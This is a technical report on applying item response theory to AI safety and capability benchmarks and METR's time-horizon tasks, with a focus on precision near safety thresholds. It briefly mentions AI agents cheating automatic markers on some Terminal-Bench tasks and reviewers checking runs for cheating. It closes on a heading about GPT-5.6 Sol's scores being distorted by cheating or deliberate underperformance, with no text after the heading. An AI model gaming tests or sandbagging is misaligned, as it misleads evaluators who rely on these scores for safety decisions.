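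The researchers scored each response as safe (1) or unsafe (0). On WMDP-Bio a correct answer counts as unsafe, so the fitted "ability" is highest for the models that know least. An evaluator interested in capability can reverse the sign of the scale without changing the item information. Guessing is a bigger problem. With four answer options, a model that knows nothing still gives the "unsafe" answer about a quarter of the time, so its chance of a "safe" result levels off near 75%. The two-parameter curve rises towards 100%, so it fits the weakest models badly. Because it ignores lucky guesses, it also overstates how much information the hardest questions provide about any model.

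Running 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio took only one day and about $100. Results for the other four benchmarks came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard.

Discrimination varies widely between items on most of these benchmarks. It varies most on WMDP-Bio, where the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is 0.97. For a model of median ability, most of WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions provide very little information, and a small group of highly discriminating questions of suitable difficulty provides most of the total, because information grows with the square of discrimination. If discrimination followed a lognormal distribution with that spread, the top 6% of items would provide about half of the benchmark's peak information. On SimpleSafety, where the ratio is 0.46, the top 6% would provide about a quarter.

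To measure how much adaptive selection shortened the test, Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the ten models' rankings on a short test and on the full benchmark. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen items needed for the two rankings to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation when the same number of items was chosen at random.

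| Benchmark | Models | Items | Spread of discrimination (SD ÷ mean) | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
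| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

On WMDP-Bio, the adaptive test needed 6% of the questions, but 78 randomly chosen questions did nearly as well. Most of that saving comes from redundancy in the benchmark, and very little comes from how the questions are chosen. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

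Adaptive selection should work better when items differ widely in discrimination, and Spagliardi and colleagues propose the ratio in the table as a rough guide to when it will help. They acknowledge that the ratio explains only part of the pattern. SimpleSafety has the lowest ratio and a large gain, while WMDP-Bio has the highest ratio and a small one. The small number of models may explain some of this. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 remained to calibrate WMDP-Bio and SafetyBench, and with so few, some items will look highly discriminating by chance.

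A correlation of 0.90 is also a loose standard, because among ten models it allows a typical error of about 1.3 places in the ranking. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a model one place out of order could be on the wrong side of a cut score.

### Eight benchmarks and more than one ability

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a larger calibration. They ran 192 models, from open models with a billion parameters to proprietary ones, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They then removed items that models had not answered or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. All eight benchmarks measure behaviour: whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones, how it handles risky health questions, and whether it tells the truth.

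The researchers calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested short versions on the remaining quarter, over 20 random splits. They built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each ability they found in the data. The table compares these tests with random sets of the same size.

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
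|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

(The errors are root-mean-square errors. The team's online summary, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes them as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small would leave the rankings almost perfect, so the figures are more likely to be on a scale of scores from 0 to 1.)

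If so, the refusal test is typically off by 4.7 percentage points. A model would have to score about eight points from a cutoff before the short test could show, with 95% confidence, which side its full-benchmark score would fall on.

Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random selection when they were very short. Ten adaptively chosen items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another test of refusals) and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of needless refusals) with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An adaptive test uses up the few highly informative items early and must then add ordinary ones, while a random sample picks up more of the informative items as it grows.

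The eight safety benchmarks measure more than one trait. A single factor explains 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. A separate fit to the individual items gave decisive evidence for at least two dimensions and weaker evidence for a third. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly (correlation 0.89), but both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, because a model that refuses more of everything scores better on the first two and worse on the third.

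Averaging the three scores partly cancels them out, because OR-Bench-Hard points in the opposite direction from the other two. Twenty-five adaptively chosen items recovered the average's ranking with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 after the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score. For these composites, correcting the direction improved precision more than choosing items adaptively did. A cut score on the uncorrected average would also be meaningless, since a model could reach it by refusing more harmful requests or by refusing fewer harmless ones.

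Capability benchmarks also measure more than one dimension. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 language models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and fitted a statistical model with one general ability and several narrower ones. Using a new language model's answers to 16 items, the statistical model predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below seven percentage points. A version with a single ability was less accurate. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which are now the most likely to approach a dangerous-capability threshold.

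### Aiming at a fixed cut instead

Fluid Benchmarking and its successors choose the most informative items at each model's own estimated ability, while the fixed tests choose items that are informative across the whole group of calibration models. Neither approach prioritizes precision at a cut score, the point where a safety decision would change.

The difference can reverse the choice of items. Suppose the calibration models' abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cut is at 2, which only about 2% of the models exceed. One item has a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0, and another has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 2.

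| Item | Average information over all models | Information at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 3, difficulty 0 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination 1.5, difficulty 2 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The first item gives more than six times as much information on average, so a designer who wants the best test for the whole group would choose it. But at the cut, the second item gives 25 times as much information as the first.

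To build a threshold test from the same calibration data, an evaluator would calculate each item's information at the threshold and choose the items with the most. All models could then answer the same fixed set, which makes their results easy to compare and removes the need for software that selects items during the test. For WMDP-Bio, the evaluator would have to recalculate which items are most informative, because Spagliardi and colleagues identified the informative group at the median model's ability. Models near a biological-weapons threshold may all correctly answer the questions that best separate median models.

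The evaluator would also report error rates near the cutoff instead of rank correlations. A test can raise its rank correlation by ordering weak models correctly, but their order has no bearing on the decision.

Krumdick and colleagues' selection method is the easiest of these to redirect toward a capability threshold, because it already picks the items that most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions for a chosen set of tasks. An evaluator could choose tasks that represent the threshold and calculate the uncertainty for a model whose ability is at that threshold. The method can also divide each item's value by the number of tokens it is likely to use, which reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7% error from 141,000 to 22,000. For agent tasks that run for hours, information per dollar matters more than information per item.

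The calibration group must also change, because calibrating items near the threshold requires models whose ability is near it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method that places new models on a scale by comparing their answers with those of reference models. Removing the strongest reference models harmed the placements far more than removing the weakest, particularly when the new model was stronger than most of the references, as a frontier model usually is in a dangerous-capability test.

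### How reliable the item values are

Calibration estimates the properties of items from models' answers, much as testing estimates the models' abilities. If the models' abilities and an item's discrimination are known, the information about the item's difficulty is the sum of a²P(1 − P) over the models that attempted it. The table uses this formula to give the lowest achievable standard error for the difficulty of an item with a discrimination of 1.5, again assuming that test-takers' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The group sizes match WMDP-Bio, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full set of models, and the average trial of a new NCLEX item.

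| Item's difficulty | 29 test-takers | 192 test-takers | 905 test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The figure for 29 test-takers and a difficulty of 4 is optimistic even as a best case. There is an 81% chance that all 29 fail the item, in which case the data give no finite estimate of its difficulty.

Models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated MMLU's 14,042 questions on 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Only 869 of these were distinct, and they were built from just 50 combinations of model family and size. Two versions of the same base model often answer the same questions correctly, so the second adds little information about a question.

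Random errors in difficulty do limited harm because they tend to cancel over a test of forty items. Errors in discrimination don't cancel, because the designer picks the items with the highest estimates, which are disproportionately those inflated by chance. In the extreme case, all the stronger calibration models happen to pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit.

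Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the inflation by splitting their models in half and calibrating the items separately on each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. These items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a prior, a statistical assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

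Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so items that keep 28% of their estimated discrimination provide about 8% of the expected information, and the true standard error is about 3.6 times the calculated one. Items that keep 68% provide about 46% of the expected information, and the true standard error is about 1.5 times the calculated one. In the earlier sequential test, an overestimate of this size more than doubled the error rate. Calibrating on all the models would do somewhat better than calibrating on half of them. If there are enough models to divide, an evaluator can also avoid much of the overestimation by choosing items with one group of models and estimating the items' final values with another.

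The reliability of a calibration also depends on the fitting software. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The two established statistical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, can become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Variational inference and a neural network called a pseudo-Siamese estimator are faster and were designed for large datasets, but they can produce unreliable rankings and item values if there are few models or if the models' abilities are skewed or clustered. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference with as few as 19 models in a calibration, so their item values for WMDP-Bio deserve particular caution.

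*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator and used its results to choose small sets of informative items. The estimator gives a single best estimate for each item, with no margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added margins of error to a fit with 12 models and 29,309 items. Only two of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with 95% confidence.

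The calculated information was just as fragile. With the single best estimates, 44% of items had almost no information at the median model's ability, and 88% had almost none at the strongest model's. When Mandujano Reyes averaged each item's information over the plausible range of its difficulty, these proportions fell to zero and 6.5%.

For example, suppose an item has a discrimination of 3 and an estimated difficulty three units above the cut. A designer who treats that estimate as exact would calculate information of about 0.001 at the cut and discard the item. But if the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 units, the item may be much closer to the cut, and its average information over the possible difficulties is about 0.13, more than a hundred times as much. The average is a fairer basis for choosing a large set of items, though any one of them may still prove useless.

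In that dataset, averaging beat the single estimates at every test length from 100 items up, but neither method reliably beat random selection at reproducing the ranking from the full set. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to how the methods were compared, since the full ranking came from the same fitted model and almost any reasonable subset can reproduce it. Even so, 12 models are a poor basis for deciding which of 29,309 items to keep.

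A calibration also goes out of date. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect future models to need a new calibration.

### Items that every model fails

Calibration is hardest when no existing model has reached the threshold. The best items are then those that a system at the threshold would pass half the time, and current models may fail all of them. Items that all current models fail are common. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice unstated problems in professional work, the eight best models all failed the same 110 of the 223 tasks.

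If every model fails an item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, because raising the assumed difficulty always makes the observed failures more likely. Adding a prior gives a finite estimate, but it mainly reflects the prior. For example, suppose 29 models with normally distributed abilities all fail an item with a discrimination of 1.5. With the prior that Spagliardi and colleagues placed on difficulty, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about 2.4, whether the item's real difficulty is 4 or 40. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate to about 3.3.

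Some of these items are broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 tasks written for a benchmark of computer work that no AI agent had passed honestly. The task author's solution failed in 14 of them. In eight, at least half of the failures came from the computing infrastructure, and in four the only way to pass was to cheat the automatic marker. Another 21 had too little evidence to show that anyone could solve them. That left 78 tasks as candidates for real difficulty, and for 53 of those the evidence included only one successful run of the author's solution.

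Broken items are dangerous in a test meant to rule a capability out, because even a model above the threshold will fail them. Of the 125 tasks, 26 had a demonstrated defect, or about one in five. Suppose eight of the forty items in the earlier fixed test are impossible to pass. A model at the cut can then pass at most 32, and the probability that the test clears this dangerous model, with a score of 14 or fewer, rises from 4% to 30%. The results of weaker models would not reveal the fault.

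For the tasks that do work, evaluators need another source of difficulty values. Expert ratings are the cheapest, but the closest evidence on such labels is discouraging. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that preset difficulty labels barely tracked how often models passed. A language model had assigned those labels during task generation, so human specialists might do better, but they would still be judging difficulty for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes how difficulties estimated from language models' answers differ from human ones in both level and spread, while the order of items from easy to hard is partly preserved. Expert ratings may therefore help to sort tasks, but they don't show how far a task lies from the cut.

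Human completion times are more objective than ratings, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses them as the difficulty scale for its software tasks. The effort that AI agents need cannot replace human times, because it cannot be measured on tasks that the agents never complete. This limitation applies to the smallest number of tokens used in a successful run, which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found to be a useful graded measure of difficulty. It also applies to Huang and colleagues' measure of a task's depth, the smallest number of turns within which a model can finish it.

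Dividing a task into stages is more promising, because current models may pass the early ones. Suppose a task has four independent, equally hard stages, and a system at the cut has an even chance of completing them all. It then passes each stage with probability 0.84. With a discrimination of 1.5, each stage's difficulty is about 1.1 units below the cut. A model that far below the cut would pass each stage half the time but complete the whole task only about 6% of the time. The stages can therefore be calibrated with weaker models than the whole task would require.

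In practice, partial credit separates models on unsolved tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) scored seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its runs, yet only 14 of the 699 combinations of model and task scored zero on every run. Partial credit barely separated the models on the hardest task, where all seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

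Dividing tasks into stages creates its own sampling problem. Huang and colleagues built 105 tasks whose stages follow one another in the same software environment, and a run ends at the first stage the model fails. Only the stronger or luckier runs reach the later stages, so the difficulty of those stages is the least well known. Because each task comes with a solution that a computer can replay, an evaluator could instead replay it through stage three and start the model at stage four. Doing this for each stage would let every model attempt every stage, but it would remove the difficulty of a long task, in which early mistakes accumulate and the model has to keep track of what it has learned. Multiplying the separate pass rates could therefore overestimate how often a model completes the whole task.

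Hints make a task easier in a similar way. If models pass a task once they are told its hardest step, the evaluator can estimate the difficulty of the hinted version. The original task is harder by however much the hint helped. An evaluator can measure that amount only on tasks that some models pass both with and without the hint, and must then assume that hints help equally on harder tasks. That assumption is weak because one hint may save a few minutes of searching while another supplies the key idea. Hinted results are therefore safer to use as a sign that models are getting close than as a way to place a task on the difficulty scale.

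Results from models below the cut also set only a lower limit on an item's difficulty. AI agents failed one of the 78 working tasks in all 33 attempts. If those were independent attempts by equally able agents, their chance of passing is below 8.7% with 95% confidence. For an item with a discrimination of 1.5, this puts the difficulty at least 1.6 units above their ability. To rule out a capability, an evaluator needs an upper limit on difficulty, which would show that a system at the cut has a good chance of passing. A working solution shows that the task is possible, but not that a system at the cut could find it. Evidence for the upper limit has to come from test-takers at or above the cut, who must be people if no model has reached it.

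## METR's time-horizon tasks: precision where hard tasks are few

Timing people on a task gives it a difficulty value even if no model can pass it. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, depends on these timings. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do.

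By the spring of 2026, the strongest models were near the top of METR's scale, which ran from tasks of about one second to tasks of 20 to 30 hours. METR had added tasks a few months earlier, so the results show how precision falls as models approach the top of a test's range and how much new hard tasks improve it.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate. Each model attempts each task six to eight times.

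A note on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the formula. For a model with horizon h and a task of length t, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the two-parameter logistic model with ability θ = ln h, difficulty b = ln t and β in place of the discrimination. Human completion time fixes each task's difficulty in advance, so fitting one model's curve doesn't require results from other models. The slope β is specific to the model being tested, unlike discrimination in ordinary item response theory, which is specific to the item. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which turns the formula into a Rasch model with known difficulties. That version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard one.

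The slopes are shallow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with that slope passes 40% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks ten times as long.

Tasks that take humans the same amount of time differ greatly in difficulty for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add little precision, which depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

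METR's confidence intervals account for this. The 228 tasks in METR's early-2026 suite came from about 80 families of similar tasks. To compute the intervals, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four standalone tasks.

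### Why precision falls at the end of the scale

If β were known, each task would give information β²P(1 − P) about ln h. With a slope of β = 0.6, a task gives the most information, 0.09, when its length equals the model's horizon. Estimating the horizon to within a factor of two either way, with 95% confidence, requires a standard error of 0.35 in ln h. That corresponds to a test information of 8, or about 89 independent tasks whose length equals the horizon.

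METR has to estimate β from the same results, so the position of the tasks matters even more. Weight each task by P(1 − P) and call the sum of the weights W. Let v be the weighted variance of the log task lengths, and m the distance from their weighted mean to ln h. Inverting the information matrix for h and β gives

SE² = (1 + m²/v) / (β²W)

If the tasks are balanced around the horizon, m is zero and only the total information, W, matters. If nearly all of them are shorter than the horizon, W is smaller and m is larger. The fit must then extrapolate from shorter tasks, and an error in the slope matters more the further the fit extrapolates.

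The table applies the formula to an invented suite of 60 independent tasks, evenly spaced on a log scale from 14 seconds to 16 hours, with a slope of 0.6. Each margin is the factor by which the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate. The formula assumes a large sample, so the widest margins are rough.

| Tasks | Model's 50% horizon | Margin for the 50% horizon | Margin for the 80% horizon |
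|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks | 15 minutes | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 60 tasks | 16 hours | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 60 tasks, plus 10 over the same range | 16 hours | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 60 tasks, plus 10 of 16 to 64 hours | 16 hours | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With the same 60 tasks, the time-horizon estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2.8 for the 15-minute model but only to within a factor of 8.8 for the 16-hour model. Adding ten tasks beyond the old range more than halves the 16-hour model's margin, while adding ten within that range barely changes it.

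### The same models on two sets of tasks

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1, had 170 tasks, including 14 that would take a human eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, for several models that METR measured on both suites.

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, old and new |
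|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 4.1, 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | 3.4, 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4, 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5, 4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of these models, gained by far the most precision. Its interval became 40% shorter on a log scale, which corresponds to 2.8 times as much information. The suite had only 34% more tasks, which would have shortened the interval by about 14% if precision depended on the number of tasks alone. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained almost nothing, because the old suite already had tasks well above and below its one-hour horizon. GPT-5's interval did not narrow either, partly because its estimate moved up towards the part of the scale with fewer tasks.

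METR also changed its testing software at the same time. When it ran the old tasks on the new software, Opus 4.5's interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes, about as wide as before, so the improvement came from the tasks. The long tasks probably account for most of it, though METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With a cut score of three hours, GPT-5's estimate would have been below the cut on the old suite and above it on the new one, although both intervals included three hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A developer who ties safeguards to a horizon would need such a rule before adding tasks, because otherwise revising the test could change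 the decision about safeguards.

### Two models near the end of the scale

Much of the gain was soon lost when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's estimated horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after METR corrected an error in the fit, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The error was a penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models, whose abilities were nearer the middle of the suite's difficulty range.

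Four tasks also had a large influence on Opus 4.6's measured horizon. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while for most models the change was within 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR believes the scores are genuine and reflect Opus 4.6's unusual skill at optimisation problems. If so, the same four tasks could overstate the horizon of a model that is good at optimisation and weaker elsewhere.

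In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and none was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

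Five tasks give little evidence about whether a model's horizon is above a cut. Suppose all five are at a cut of 16 hours. A model at the cut has a 3% chance of passing all five, so a perfect score would rule the capability in with 95% confidence, but four passes would not. With a slope of 0.6, even a model whose horizon is four times the cut would get a perfect score only 16% of the time. The whole interval for Mythos Preview was above eight hours, so its result could rule in a horizon of eight hours. It could neither rule in nor rule out a horizon of 40 hours, a working week.

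### A 50% horizon and an 80% horizon need different tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the alarm over Mythos Preview, arguing that the suite was nearly exhausted only at a 50% success rate and still had plenty of room at 80%. The formula supports this, since the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about a tenth of the 50% horizon if the slope is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 1.6 hours, and the invented suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that.

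The margins in the table for the 80% horizon come from the same formula, with m measured from the 80% point. For the 16-hour model, the suite measures the 80% horizon much more precisely than the 50% horizon, and adding ten tasks within the old range improves the 80% estimate as much as adding ten very long ones. For the 15-minute model, the 50% estimate is more precise. An evaluator therefore has to decide which success rate matters before commissioning tasks. A low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again after each failure, while a company delegating work that is hard to check may need a rate above 98%.

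METR also derives both the 50% and 80% horizons from one two-parameter curve, so failures on very short tasks can change both. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed such tasks. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, a failure on a four-second task is about 40 times as probable with a slope of 0.6 as with a slope of 1, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallow. When METR changed all the failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

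This is a serious fault in a threshold test, since results on trivial tasks can move a model across a ten-hour threshold. METR tried about ten other methods, including a common slope, curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks, and plain averages of success on tasks of similar length. Estimates from the reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and about 2 for its 80% horizon. Most methods gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard one. An evaluator interested in a single threshold can avoid much of this uncertainty by using tasks close to it and reporting the success rate on them directly.

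This kind of test can't measure horizons at much higher success rates. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 27 seconds. One of the measure's main authors at METR, writing about its limits, estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model with a 99% success rate would pass all 300 only 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence of a higher rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

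### Errors in the human times

All these intervals treat task lengths as exact. Yet METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and had estimated the rest. The first suite had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks, so the expansion added precision at the long end of the scale, but the task lengths there became less certain.

METR checked its estimates of task length against measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three. These errors tend to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks rated longest include some whose lengths were overestimated.

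To estimate how errors in the task lengths affect the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the error could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

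*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The increase is small because independent errors partly average out over many tasks. An error shared by all the tasks would not average out. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than the intended standard, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

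METR leaves out failed human attempts, which may be one cause of such a shift. It does so because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but someone who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler counted failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. This correction works in the opposite direction to METR's correction for noisy estimates, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

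The rate of progress is much more certain, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying all the task lengths by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but it can change whether a model is above a fixed threshold of, say, 40 hours of human work. METR's author regards the long-run trend as the main result and the horizon of any particular model as much less certain. The author says the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite should be taken literally, and that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

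Human time may also be an uneven scale for AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range the relation was close to what METR assumed. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between two and 30 minutes, a small error in estimating a model's ability becomes a large error in its horizon, so a cutoff at ten minutes would separate models poorly however many ten-minute tasks the suite contained.

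Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, sets difficulty by design instead. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes building a separate set of evaluations for each difficulty level, running each evaluation several times and plotting the success rate against the level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which this curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. The method needs no human timing, and the designers can write more evaluations at whichever level matters to a decision. A 10% rate also requires much harder tasks than a 50% rate does. On METR's scale, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 10% horizon of more than 600 hours. However, the levels depend on the designers' judgement of what makes a task hard. The method doesn't measure how far apart two levels are, and results from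 models still have to confirm that the success rate falls from each level to the next. Irregular treats the level as one input to a risk assessment, since an attack may require several capabilities in combination.

### The November 2026 tasks

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the strongest public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler considered equals a little over four months of progress.

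METR had extended the suite with open-ended work and with problems that it expected to occupy a person for much longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The time horizon still measured task difficulty by human completion time. Estimating a 27-hour time horizon to within a factor of two would take about 89 tasks of that length at the slope used above, and one successful human attempt at each would take about 2,400 hours of skilled work in total.

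Human performance is also becoming less useful for comparison. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A task that no human tester completes has no measured time, so the hardest tasks are the most likely to need an estimated time.

The open-ended tasks test judgement that matters in AI research, and models did much worse on them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Having no useful designs shows that the models are below the required standard, but not how far below. *MIT Technology Review* considered the main uncertainty to be how far progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to work whose success is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration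 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead used internal company evidence to assess research speed.

OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that the difference could be large. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges has a slope of about 0.66, close to the slope for Opus 4.6, and crosses 50% at roughly 2.2 hours, which is less than a tenth of 27 hours. The agents and the scoring differ from METR's, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the threshold were eight hours, current models would be above it on METR's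 tasks and below it on OpenAI's.

A METR author gives similar warnings about the earlier suites. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and METR's tasks were tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and little need for background knowledge. Reviewers also check suspicious runs by hand for cheating, which later complicated the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

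The author also doubts that the scale can be usefully extended to months or years. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, and the suite at that time had no task in which a model dealt with a human over several exchanges. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it could do the project alone. The author says there is no right answer about which it means without tasks that separate the two cases.

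## GPT-5.6 Sol: scores distorted by cheating or deliberate underperformance

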